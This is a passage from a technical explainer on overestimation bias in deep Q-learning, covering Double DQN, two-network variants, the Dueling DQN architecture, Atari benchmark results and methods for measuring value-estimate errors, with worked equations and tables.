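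Given the same two networks, the Double DQN target never exceeds the DQN target, because the target network's value for any action can't exceed that network's maximum. The lower target isn't always more accurate. If C is truly worth 1.3, DQN's target is correct and Double DQN's is much too low. If all three actions are worth 1, the correct target is 0.99, so DQN's is about 0.3 too high and Double DQN's is about 0.2 too low. The argument for Double DQN is about the average over many transitions.

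The target network could instead choose the action and the online network value it. In the example, the target network would choose C and the online network would value it at 0.9, giving a target of 0.891. *Deep Double Q-learning* cites earlier experiments in which this version was less stable than both DQN and Double DQN. One likely reason is that the values in its targets change with every gradient step, which the target network was meant to prevent.

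### How much bias remains

The target network is an old copy of the online network, so the two share many of their errors. Immediately after each copy, the networks are identical, and DQN and Double DQN compute the same targets. The targets diverge only as further training changes the online network. In the original settings, there is a gradient update every four steps and a copy every 10,000, so the online network receives 2,500 updates between copies.

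Van Hasselt and colleagues give no formula for the bias that remains. The following calculation is not theirs, and it relies on simplified assumptions. Take a state with equally good actions. For each action $a$, let $X_a$ be the online network's error and $Y_a$ the target network's. Assume that these errors are jointly normal with mean zero and the same standard deviation, that errors for different actions are independent, and that the two errors for the same action have correlation $c$. Then

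$$Y_a = c\,X_a + \sqrt{1-c^2}\; Z_a$$

where $Z_a$ has mean zero and is independent of all the online network's errors. Let $a^*$ be the action with the largest $X_a$, which is the one the online network chooses. This choice depends only on the online errors, so $Z_{a^*}$ averages zero. The average error of the value that goes into the target is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{a^*}] = c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a X_a\right]$$

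DQN would use the maximum of the $Y_a$, which has the same average as the maximum of the $X_a$, so Double DQN's bias is $c$ times DQN's. With four actions and a standard deviation of 1, DQN's bias is 1.03 before discounting. Double DQN's is 0.93 if the correlation is 0.9 and about 0.5 if it is 0.5. The bias is not reduced when the correlation is 1, as it is just after a copy, and it disappears when the correlation is 0, which is van Hasselt's result. If the correlation stayed constant, the bias that accumulates through bootstrapping would also be multiplied by $c$, because it is proportional to the bias of one target.

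The same method applies when two actions are worth 1 and 0 and their estimation errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The online network chooses the worse action 24% of the time, which lowers the average true value of the chosen action by 0.24. The chosen action's online error averages 0.44, and a share $c$ of that carries over to the target network. The bias relative to the best action is therefore about −0.24 + 0.44$c$.

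| Correlation between the networks' errors | Bias of the Double DQN target before discounting |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | +0.16 |
| 1 (same as DQN) | +0.20 |

Double DQN can overestimate or underestimate, depending on how similar the two networks are. In this example, the two effects cancel at a correlation of about 0.55. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are neither normal nor independent between actions, and the correlation changes during training. But they suggest that using a recent copy of a network will usually leave some overestimation, and that using two fully separate networks may cause underestimation.

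### The 2015 Atari results

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN on the 49 Atari games from the *Nature* paper, using the settings already tuned for DQN and changing only the target. They compared the networks' average value estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents obtained. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In the games they plotted, Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its actual returns, and its policy often obtained higher returns than DQN's.

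The most extreme cases were Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN's estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose. Learning was much more stable in both games with Double DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed the instability to overoptimism rather than to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, because Double DQN has all three too. Only the target differed, so this is good evidence that the way DQN takes the maximum contributed to the collapse, though bootstrapping must also have helped the errors grow so large. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way values become inflated, in which a reward for an action also raises that action's estimate in the similar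 next state, and the target then feeds the increase back.

The researchers tested the trained agents in two ways. In the first, each episode began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing ("no-ops") and lasted up to five minutes. An agent might still do well on this test by memorizing a sequence of moves that works from the usual start. The second test therefore began from 100 positions in a human expert's games, ran for up to 30 minutes, and counted only the points scored after the start. The table gives human-normalized scores over the 49 games.

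| Test | | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not reported |
| | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not reported |
| Human starts | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The medians are more informative than the means, which depend heavily on a few games. The tuned agent scored 7,221% in Video Pinball, which accounts for 147 points of its mean of 475%. Double DQN's advantage was larger with human starts, where its median was nearly twice DQN's. This suggests that its policies relied less on familiar situations.

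With no-op starts, some scores more than doubled. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, Asterix from 70% to 180%, and Double Dunk from 17% to 397%. But scores fell in 18 of the 49 games, including Centipede (from 63% to 21%), Venture (from 32% to 8%) and Atlantis (from 452% to 321%). With human starts, scores fell in only eight games, and only three of those, Chopper Command, Gravitar and Robotank, also fell with no-op starts. Atlantis rose from 478% to 1,884% with human starts.

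Much of the variation between games may therefore be due to chance. The DQN scores came from two earlier publications, not from new runs alongside Double DQN, so ordinary differences between training runs also affect the comparison. The choice of starting positions can also change the result considerably. In Wizard of Wor, Double DQN scored 111% and DQN 67% with no-op starts, but with human starts both did worse than random play, at −17% for Double DQN and −15% for DQN.

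The tuned version reached 144% in that game. Its main change was to increase the interval between copies to the target network from 10,000 to 30,000, so that the two networks are nearly identical less of the time. The paper gives these intervals in frames, but *Deep Double Q-learning* treats the longer one as 30,000 agent steps, or 7,500 gradient updates. If so, a full training run has about 1,700 copies instead of 5,000. A longer interval also delays the effect of a newly learned reward on the targets for earlier states.

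The higher scores cannot all be due to the copy interval, because the researchers also reduced random actions from 10% to 1% in training and to 0.1% in testing, and used one bias term for all actions in the network's last layer. They report that each change helped, except for the reduced exploration in Tennis, where the tuned score fell from 220% to 93%. The 116.7% median therefore reflects both Double DQN and better settings. The 88.4% median is the fairer comparison with DQN, although it used settings chosen for DQN.

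### Training two value functions

Double DQN borrows the separate choosing and valuing from Double Q-learning, but it does not train a second set of values or divide the data. Prabhat Nagarajan, Martha White and Marlos Machado added both in *Deep Double Q-learning*, a 2025 paper that they later revised. Their algorithm, DDQL, trains two value functions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, each with its own target network. When it updates $Q_1$, the older copy of $Q_1$ chooses the next action and the older copy of $Q_2$ values it:

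$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_1^-);\, \theta_2^-\big)$$

The target for $Q_2$ swaps the roles of the two networks. Older copies of the networks choose and value the action, so the targets stay fixed until the next copies are made. In Double DQN, the action chosen for the target can change with every update of the online network.

In the standard version of DDQL, the two value functions share all the hidden layers but have separate output layers. Each trains on its own random batches from the same replay buffer, so over time most transitions will probably train both. DDQL updates both functions together every eight steps, and Double DQN makes one update every four steps, so the total number of updates is the same.

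The researchers compared DDQL with the tuned Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. They made the games harder than in the 2015 work by having the simulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero. DDQL also overestimated, but less than Double DQN in 42 games. Over the whole of training, DDQL scored higher in 47 games. Its average score over the middle half of the human-normalized results was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

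DDQL makes gradient updates half as often as Double DQN, which could reduce overestimation by giving errors fewer chances to build up. When the researchers doubled DDQL's update rate on 11 games, it still overestimated less than Double DQN, but its scores fell. Halving Double DQN's update rate did not improve its scores. The second value function therefore seems to account for at least part of the benefit, although DDQL needs the less frequent updates to perform at its best.

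### When less bias did not improve play

Nagarajan, White and Machado then made the two value functions more independent. One variant shares only the convolutional layers, which process the screen image, and the other uses two separate networks. As the functions shared less, overestimation generally fell, and both variants often underestimated action values. This fits the calculation above if less sharing makes the errors less correlated. Scores did not follow the same order, as the overall averages and the final scores in three games show.

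| Algorithm | Layers the two functions share | Average score compared with Double DQN | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | only one function is trained | | 3,544 | 6,415 | 629 |
| DDQL | all hidden layers | +31% | 5,609 | 19,617 | 1,160 |
| Partly separate | convolutional layers only | +32% | 9,559 | 30,658 | 6 |
| Fully separate | none | +23% | 7,593 | 9,693 | 0 |

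All three versions beat Double DQN on average, but the fully separate networks, which had the least overestimation, gained the least. They scored nothing in Venture. Shared layers probably help because both value functions then train the same representation of the screen.

Separating the data had a similar effect. On the same 11 games, the researchers gave each value function its own replay buffer of half the usual size, so that no transition could train both. Overestimation fell substantially, nearly to zero for standard DDQL, but scores were slightly lower than with one buffer. The change did substantial harm to the fully separate networks, which already tended to underestimate. Each network then had to learn from half as much stored data, without help from the other's training.

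These experiments show that methods for removing overestimation can have drawbacks. They don't show that removing it was itself harmful, because they changed the architecture or the data as well as the bias. The researchers generally recommend standard DDQL because it is simple, and the partly separate version if overestimation is a major concern.

Double Q-learning also underestimated values in the one-state problem used by Li and colleagues, where every action's reward averages zero and the correct value is 0. Its highest value ended at −27 with 20 actions and −53 with 80, while Q-learning's ended at +25 and +40. Both methods were less accurate with more actions, and Double Q-learning was further from the correct value in both cases.

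This seems to contradict van Hasselt's proof, which gives no bias when all actions are equally good. The difference probably comes from how the agent collects its data. The roulette experiment updated every action in every round, but Li and colleagues' agent mostly tries the action with the highest sum of values in the two tables. If one table has a very high value for an action and the other a very low one, the agent may rarely try it. The first table will still keep choosing that action for its targets, and the second will keep supplying the low value. The errors in the two tables are then negatively correlated, and the estimates are too low even though all actions are equally good.

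Li and colleagues also trained networks on six small games, multiplying the number of available actions by 20 or 40. Double DQN scored lower than DQN in four of the six. The difference was clear in Asterix (3.5 against 5.6) and Pixelcopter, but very small in Breakout and Space Invaders. These results may not apply directly to the 2015 algorithm, because Li and colleagues' Double DQN may have trained two networks. They gave every method except Q-learning two tables in the one-state problem and kept the same configurations for the networks.

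Li and colleagues' own method lets the user adjust the bias. It selects the $K$ actions with the highest values in one table, and the target uses the other table's highest value among those $K$. With $K = 1$ this is Double Q-learning, and with $K$ equal to the number of actions it takes the maximum over all actions, as Q-learning does. In the one-state problem with 40 actions, the final estimate was −2.4 with $K = 4$ and +3.9 with $K = 5$, so a suitable $K$ nearly removed the bias. In the small games, the highest scores came with $K = 2$ in Space Invaders, 3 in Asterix, 4 in Seaquest, 7 in Breakout, and 8 in Pong and Pixelcopter. They picked the best $K$ for each game after seeing the scores, which favors their method in comparisons with the others. Someone training on a new problem would have to find $K$ by trial, and the $K$ that gives the most accurate values may not give the best policy.

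## Dueling DQN: splitting the estimate into state value and advantage

Dueling DQN replaces the network that DQN and Double DQN share, and it can be trained with either method's target. Wang and colleagues designed it for states in which the choice of action makes little difference. In the driving game Enduro, for example, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. An ordinary Q-network has to learn a value for each action even on an empty road, although all those values depend mostly on how well the race is going.

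The design splits an action value into two parts. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than that:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If a state is worth 10 and an action in it is worth 9, the action's advantage is −1. Under a policy that always takes the best action, a state is worth as much as its best action, so that action has an advantage of 0 and no action has a positive one. In 1993, Leemon Baird proposed learning state values and advantages separately. Wang and colleagues built this separation into a network that still outputs Q-values, so any algorithm that trains a Q-network can train theirs.

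### How the two streams combine

The network begins with the same three convolutional layers as DQN, then splits into two streams, each with a layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs one number, $V(s)$, and the advantage stream outputs one number per action, $A(s,a)$. The network then combines these into action values. The replay buffer, the target network and the loss need no changes.

If the two streams are simply added, different combinations of state value and advantages can produce the same action values. Suppose the action values in a state should be 12, 11 and 7. A state value of 12 with advantages of 0, −1 and −5 produces them, but so does a state value of 1,000 with advantages of −988, −989 and −993. The training loss depends only on the sums, so it is the same for both splits. Wang and colleagues report that plain addition performed poorly in practice.

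One remedy is to subtract the largest advantage:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \max_{a'} A(s,a')\right)$$

The bracket is zero for the best action, so $V(s)$ has to equal the highest action value, which is 12 in the example. The other remedy subtracts the mean over the $m$ actions:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\right)$$

The bracketed terms now add up to zero, so $V(s)$ has to equal the mean action value, which is 10, and the terms are 2, 1 and −3.

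Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean because it made training more stable. Suppose the advantage stream's outputs are 2, 1 and −3, and an update raises the first to 3. If the network subtracts the maximum, the best action's value stays the same and the other two each fall by 1. If it subtracts the mean, the best action's value rises by 2/3 and the others fall by only 1/3. With 18 actions, the others would fall by 1/18. The researchers also tried a smoothed version of the maximum, which gave similar results, but used the simpler mean in all their reported experiments. Either subtraction shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so the advantage stream alone is enough to rank them and choose one.

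Subtracting the mean advantage makes the names of the streams slightly inaccurate. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* that the "value" stream outputs the mean action value, not the value of the greedy policy. If one of four actions is worth 8 and the others are worth 0, the stream should output 2, although an agent that acts greedily can expect 8. A dueling network's estimate of the greedy policy's value is its largest combined output, not the output of the value stream.

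### The maximization bias is still there

The target still uses the largest of several noisy outputs. An error in the value stream shifts all of them equally, so it does not affect which is largest, but errors in the advantages do. Suppose three actions are all worth 10 and the value stream correctly outputs 10. The three bracketed terms should be zero, but noise makes them +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, so the maximum is 10.3. Because the bracketed terms always add up to zero, at least one is positive unless all of them are zero. When actions are equally good, any difference the network finds between them therefore puts the maximum above the value stream's output. Van Hasselt and colleagues also assumed that errors add up to zero in deriving their lower bound on overestimation.

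For this reason, developers usually train dueling networks with the Double DQN target, as Wang and colleagues did on Atari. *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer* (2026) calls the two methods complementary. Applied work sometimes fails to distinguish their effects. *Dueling Deep Reinforcement Learning for Financial Time Series* (2025) credits the separate streams with reducing overestimation, but the formula it gives is the mean-subtracted one above, which does not correct for overestimation. The architecture could still help indirectly by making the estimated differences between actions less noisy, but only measurements could show whether it does.

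### What one update does to the other actions

In a single table of action values, an update changes only the entry for the action taken. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding update for a dueling table, which stores $V(s)$ and $A(s,a)$ directly, without a neural network. Let $h$ be the step size, $m$ the number of actions, and $d$ the error (the target minus the current estimate for the action taken). The update adds $hd$ to the state value and $hd(1 - 1/m)$ to the advantage of the action taken, and subtracts $hd/m$ from every other advantage. The changes to the advantages sum to zero, so the mean advantage stays the same.

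Daley and colleagues stop there, but adding the two parts gives the change in each action value:

$$\text{action taken:}\quad hd + hd\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = hd\left(2 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

$$\text{every other action:}\quad hd - \frac{hd}{m} = hd\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Suppose all four actions in a state have an estimate of 5, the target for the action taken is 9, and the step size is 0.1.

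| | Action taken | Each other action |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After, single table | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| After, dueling table | 5.7 | 5.3 |

With $m$ actions, the estimated value of an action the agent did not take moves $(m-1)/(2m-1)$ as far as that of the action it took. This ratio is 1/3 for two actions, 3/7 for four and 17/35 for 18, and it approaches one half as the number of actions grows.

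The difference between the action taken and the others grows by 0.4 in both tables, because the dueling update is the ordinary one plus an equal amount for every action. Lee (2026), in *Spectral Analysis of Dueling Q-Learning*, describes this as using separate step sizes for the part that all actions share and for the differences between them, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses one step size for both. In the dueling table above, the step for the shared part is $m$ times as large as the step for the differences. For a given error, one dueling update therefore changes the ranking of actions within a state as ordinary Q-learning would, but it changes the overall level of the state's action values faster, and the targets for earlier states depend on that level.

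Tang, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning*, give an example of how sharing a state value across actions can speed up learning. A state has two actions, and the agent has tried only the first. If the target for an earlier state uses the value of the second action, an ordinary table supplies that action's initial value. With a shared state value, the estimate for the second action already reflects what the agent has learned about the state. They expect sharing to hurt when values differ much more between actions within a state than between states.

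### Actions the agent never tries

The same arithmetic shows where the estimate for an untried action ends up. Suppose all four estimates start at 0, and the agent takes only one of the actions, whose target is always 7. In a dueling table, that action's estimate approaches 7 and the other three approach 3. In a single table, they stay at 0. If the agent tries $n$ of the $m$ actions and their targets stay fixed, each untried action approaches this fraction of the tried actions' average target:

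$$\frac{n(m-1)}{n(m-1) + m}$$

The fraction is 69% when the agent has tried three of four actions, and 94% when it has tried 17 of 18. A dueling table therefore gives an untried action roughly the same value as the others, pulled somewhat towards the starting value. This is a sensible estimate for a button that does nothing, but it is too high for steering off a bridge, and no transition in the data would lower it.

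The estimate also moves down when the tried actions turn out badly. If the target in the first example is −7, the tried action's value falls to −7 and the others fall to −3, so the greedy policy switches to one of the untried actions. With a single table, the untried actions would stay at 0 and the greedy policy would make the same choice.

These fractions are exact only for tables. In any Q-network, updating one action's value can also change the others through the shared hidden layers, but the size and even the direction of that change depend on the weights. The dueling architecture adds a built-in tendency for the values of all actions in a state to rise and fall together.

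### The corridor experiment

Wang and colleagues first tested the dueling network in an environment where they could calculate the correct action values. It was a path of three connected corridors, two with 10 states and one with 50. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and the researchers added copies of "do nothing" to make versions with 10 and 20 actions. They trained a dueling network and a single-stream network to estimate the values of a fixed policy, and measured the squared error over all states and actions. The single-stream network had hidden layers of 50 units, and the dueling network split the later ones into two streams of 25 units each.

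With five actions, both networks learned at about the same speed. With 10 and 20, the dueling network learned faster, and its lead grew with the number of actions. This is consistent with the table calculation, in which the shared part of the update grows in proportion to $m$.

The experiment favored the dueling network in two ways. The extra actions were identical, so it was always right to share values between them. The fixed policy also took the best action except on one step in a thousand, when it picked at random. With 20 actions, it took each inferior action about once in 20,000 steps, so most of the error was probably in values for which the networks had very little direct data. The experiment did not test for maximization bias, because the targets averaged over the policy's actions instead of taking a maximum.

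### The Atari results

In their main test, Wang and colleagues trained the dueling network on 57 Atari games with the Double DQN target. They also limited the size of each gradient (gradient clipping), which the earlier Double DQN had not done. To separate the effect of clipping from that of the dueling design, they retrained a single-stream Double DQN with clipping and a wider hidden layer of 1,024 units, which gave it roughly as many weights as the dueling network. The table gives human-normalized scores.

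| Agent | No-op starts, median | No-op starts, mean | Human starts, median | Human starts, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling, with clipping | 151.5% | 373.1% | 117.1% | 343.8% |
| Single stream of similar size, with clipping | 132.6% | 341.2% | 114.1% | 302.8% |
| Earlier Double DQN | 117.8% | 307.3% | 110.9% | 332.9% |
| DQN | 79.1% | 227.9% | 68.5% | 219.6% |

With no-op starts, the dueling network's median score was 34 points above the earlier Double DQN's. The single-stream control also beat the earlier Double DQN, by 15 points, which the researchers attribute mostly to clipping. The architecture accounts for the other 19 points, or somewhat fewer if the slightly lower learning rate they chose for the dueling network also helped. With human starts, the dueling network's median was only 3 points above the control's.

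The dueling network beat the control in 43 of the 57 games, including 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions and 17 of the other 27. This fits the corridor result, although games with 18 actions may differ from the rest in other ways.

The dueling network scored 50,254 in Seaquest, up from 16,453 for the earlier Double DQN, and 6,427 in Space Invaders, up from 2,526. In Video Pinball the score fell from 309,942 to 98,210. The clearest failure was Freeway, where Double DQN scored 33.3 and the dueling network 0.0. Freeway has only three actions, so there was less to gain from sharing a state value across them, but that doesn't explain a score of zero. The architecture can learn the game, because it scored 33.0 when the researchers combined it with prioritized replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often.

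Combining the dueling network with prioritized replay raised the median score from no-op starts to 172.1%, compared with 123.7% for a single-stream network with prioritized replay. But the combination scored only 932 in Seaquest, where each method alone scored more than 26,000. Scores for single games can evidently vary widely, so aggregate scores are better evidence than the result of any one game.

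### Small differences between large values

Wang and colleagues also justify the split by the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest action values in a state. After they trained a single-stream Double DQN on Seaquest, the average state value was about 15 and the average action gap about 0.04. Suppose the two best actions are worth 15.00 and 14.96. If the network rates the first 0.03 too low and the second 0.03 too high, it ranks the second action higher, although each error is only 0.2% of the value. A small update can therefore make the greedy policy switch abruptly.

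In a dueling network, the value stream can represent the state value of 15, and the advantage stream can represent the small differences between actions. An error of 0.03 in the value stream shifts both action values equally, so it cannot change their order, though an error in the advantage stream still can. Wang and colleagues conclude that the architecture is robust to such noise, but they support this with game scores and do not report the action gap for a trained dueling network.

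A single wrong choice between such actions reduces the expected return by only 0.04. If an agent lost that much at every step with a discount of 0.99, the total loss would be 0.04/0.01 = 4, more than a quarter of the state's value. Small gaps also increase the maximization bias.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured action gaps and overestimation for a related design, the mean-expansion layer. The network produces one number per action, and the layer adds a multiple of their mean to each. With two actions, outputs of 3 and 1 and a multiple of 2, the layer adds 4 to both and gives action values of 7 and 5. When they added the layer to DQN, overestimation fell in all 57 Atari games tested, and the action gap grew relative to the average value in most of them. They suggest that spreading each error over all the actions may keep a single outlier from raising the maximum, but they say they have no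 full explanation.

They reported overestimation only for DQN with and without the layer, so this is not direct evidence for Dueling DQN. The layer also shares much more of each update between actions than dueling does. In a table with four actions and their usual setting, where the multiple equals the number of actions, the value of an untaken action moves 6/7 as far as the value of the one taken, compared with 3/7 for the dueling update.

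### Recent tests

The same researchers compared Dueling DQN with a modern version of DQN on the 57 games, with five runs per game, and found no overall improvement. By my count of the final scores, Dueling DQN scored higher in 31 games, lower in 24 and the same in two.

The largest differences favored dueling DQN in some games and DQN in others. In Up and Down, dueling DQN scored 46,006 and DQN scored 10,570, but in Venture, dueling DQN scored 0 and DQN scored 1,209. Both scored about 34 in Freeway.

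All 18 actions were available in every game, which should have favored dueling if the earlier pattern held. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that dueling may help more in older implementations, since their DQN used a newer optimizer, Adam, and squared error instead of the Huber loss. They also used the ordinary DQN target, whereas Wang and colleagues used Double DQN's. Tang and colleagues had found that dueling with all 18 actions improved on a baseline whose targets included several steps of observed rewards.

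Daley and colleagues found no clear winner between DQN and Dueling DQN on five simplified Atari-style games, with 30 runs of each. But dueling learned far faster than Q-learning in a small table problem where the best action in every state was worth 1,000 and all the others 998, so almost all of each action's value was common to every action. They also proposed a version that drops the mean subtraction and instead determines the split between state value and advantage by penalizing large outputs from either stream. It beat both DQN and Dueling DQN in all five games, and it later outperformed both across the 57 Atari games. Sharing values between actions seems useful, but subtracting the mean may not be the best way to do it.

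Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests whether the dueling architecture itself changes overestimation. *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning* (Xue, Kudenko and Khosla, 2026) compares a method that removes the maximum from the update with several baselines, including Dueling DQN. It reports that the method performs as well as or better than the baselines on ten Atari games, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the two streams.

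Evidence from fixed data is equally limited. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a standard dueling DQN with a robust version designed to withstand environment changes. On test data that differed from the training data, the robust version scored 0.729 and the standard one 0.696 on a measure of how well each predicted the effect of showing ads. Both used dueling networks, so the comparison cannot show whether a single-stream network would have done better or worse.

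Tang and colleagues' tabular experiments come closer to learning from logged data, because the behaviour policy stayed fixed while the learner's estimates changed. That policy mixed random actions with a fixed choice in each state. Dueling did better than ordinary Q-learning when the policy was nearly random, but about as poorly when it almost always made the fixed choice. In the latter case, a version that weights the mean by how often the behaviour policy takes each action did much better. Logs from doctors or control systems often resemble this case, with a few common actions and many rare ones. But the analysis behind the weighted version assumes that the behaviour policy takes every action at least occasionally, so it does not cover actions that are missing from a log.

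## Measuring overestimation while the agent can still act

Game scores alone don't show whether a change of target or architecture has reduced overestimation. While the agent can still act, there is a direct way to find out. Pause training, let the agent follow its greedy policy for several episodes, and record the network's estimate for each action it takes. When an episode ends, work backwards from the last step to find the return that followed each action:

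$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and $G$ is zero after the episode ends. The overestimation is the average of $Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t$ over all recorded steps.

Take an episode that passes through three states, with a discount of 0.9.

| State | Estimate | Reward | Return from this state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 | +0.79 |
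| B | 2.2 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | +0.30 |
| C | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The estimates average 1.93 and the returns 1.54, so the network overestimates by 0.40, or 26% of the average return.

The returns must use the same rewards as training. Suppose the game really gave 0, 10 and 50 points, and training clipped these to 0, 1 and 1. The discounted returns in points would average 51.5, and the network would seem to underestimate by almost 50.

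The errors in the table grow towards the start of the episode. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) show that an estimate's total error is the discounted sum of the one-step errors from that step onwards. The estimate for C is 0.1 above its reward, so its one-step error is 0.1. The estimate for B is 2.2, but its reward plus the discounted estimate for C is 1.99, so its one-step error is 0.21. For A, the one-step error is 2.5 − 0.9 × 2.2 = 0.52. The discounted sum from A is 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.79, which is the error in the table.

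A low training loss doesn't rule out overestimation. At a discount of 0.99, if a network's value estimates exceed their one-step targets by only 0.05 at every step of a long episode, the estimates are about 5 too high.

### Choices that affect the result

Overestimation is measured against the return of the greedy policy, partly because nobody knows the optimal values of an Atari game. This comparison can also reveal errors that a comparison with the optimal values would miss. If the best possible return is 10, the network's estimate is 8 and the greedy policy obtains 5, the estimate is 2 below the optimal value but 3 above the return of the network's own policy.

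**Exploration.** Random actions usually lower the return, and the drop looks like overestimation. Nagarajan, White and Machado therefore used only 0.1% random actions when they measured the Atari agents in *Deep Double Q-learning*. At that rate, an agent has about a 10% chance of taking a random action in the next 100 steps, whereas at 5% it would take about five. They kept some randomness because a purely greedy agent can get stuck. In Breakout, the player has to press "fire" to launch a new ball after losing a life, and a greedy agent that rates another button higher will wait until time runs out.

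**Unfinished episodes.** The same researchers paused training every 250,000 steps to run a 125,000-step test, and discarded the episode still in progress when each test ended. If an episode reached 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play, they stopped it and used the network's last estimate in place of the missing rewards.

This substitution hides part of the error. If the three-state episode stopped on arrival at C, the return from B would become 1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.99, and the measured error at B would fall from 0.30 to 0.21. Counting the missing rewards as zero would be worse here, raising the measured error at B to 1.20. The substitution hardly matters in a long episode. At a discount of 0.99, the last estimate has a weight below 0.005 in the return from any state more than about 530 steps before the cut, and 98% of the states in a 27,000-step episode are that early. In 37 of the 57 games,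 no test episode reached the limit.

A test of 125,000 steps provides far fewer than 125,000 independent measurements, because neighboring steps share most of their future rewards. The measurements also all come from one trained network, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. *Deep Double Q-learning* averages five training runs per game, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used six for their 2015 comparison of DQN and Double DQN.

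Fujimoto and colleagues compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that began from states in the replay buffer. Starting from stored states covers situations that the current policy may rarely reach, but the environment must allow it. Their algorithms were for continuous actions, such as motor forces, and used a second network to choose the action.

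**The spread of the errors.** The average error can mislead, because an equal error in every action value leaves the greedy policy unchanged. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also reports the standard deviation of the errors, and divides both figures by the size of the average return. In the three-state example, the standard deviation is 0.29, or 19% of the average return. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots with 20 updates per step instead of the usual one. On a four-legged robot, a standard algorithm had very uneven errors and learned slowly. Their method, which trains ten value functions and uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random in each target, had a small, nearly uniform underestimate and learned much faster.

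In a game with random outcomes, returns vary even when every estimate is correct, so the standard deviation never falls to zero. It also measures how errors vary across the states and actions the policy visits, whereas the greedy choice depends on how errors differ between actions in the same state. A greedy run tests only the action with the highest estimate in each state. To test another action, the agent has to return to the same state, take that action and then follow the greedy policy.

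### Values that cannot be true

A second check, which needs no test episodes, is to log the network's largest absolute output during training. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, any output above 100 or below −100 is wrong, whatever the policy.

The check can reveal overestimation but can't rule it out, since a network that outputs 60 where the true value is 5 still passes. Knowledge of the task can make the limits tighter. If a game has no negative rewards, no true value can be negative. If the agent can score at most once every ten steps, the upper limit falls to 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5.

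*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) uses a related rule of thumb, that the average value estimate should be roughly a tenth of the episode score. Episodes in the paper last 1,000 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99. An agent that steadily earns 0.6 per step scores 600, and its discounted return from a typical state is about 0.6 × 100 = 60.

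### How values can grow without a maximum

Maximization bias and the deadly triad of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data can both produce impossible value estimates. The triad can push estimates away from the true values even when there is only one action and so nothing to maximize over.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) constructed a two-state example in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* that can be worked by hand. The first state always leads to the second, and the second always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states are worth zero. The learner has a single weight $w$ and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. Setting $w = 0$ makes both estimates exact.

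Suppose the learner updates only the first state, with step size $\alpha$. The target is the discounted estimate of the second state, $2\gamma w$, so the weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If $\gamma$ is greater than one half, each update moves $w$ further from zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098. Starting from 1, it reaches about 2.5 after ten updates and 11,500 after a hundred. Each update raises the estimate for the first state towards its target, but because the weight is shared, it also raises the target by about twice as much.

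Updates at the second state pull the other way. Its estimate is $2w$ and its target $2\gamma w$, and the estimate changes twice as fast as the weight, so

$$\Delta w = 2\alpha\,(2\gamma w - 2w) = -4\alpha\,(1-\gamma)\,w$$

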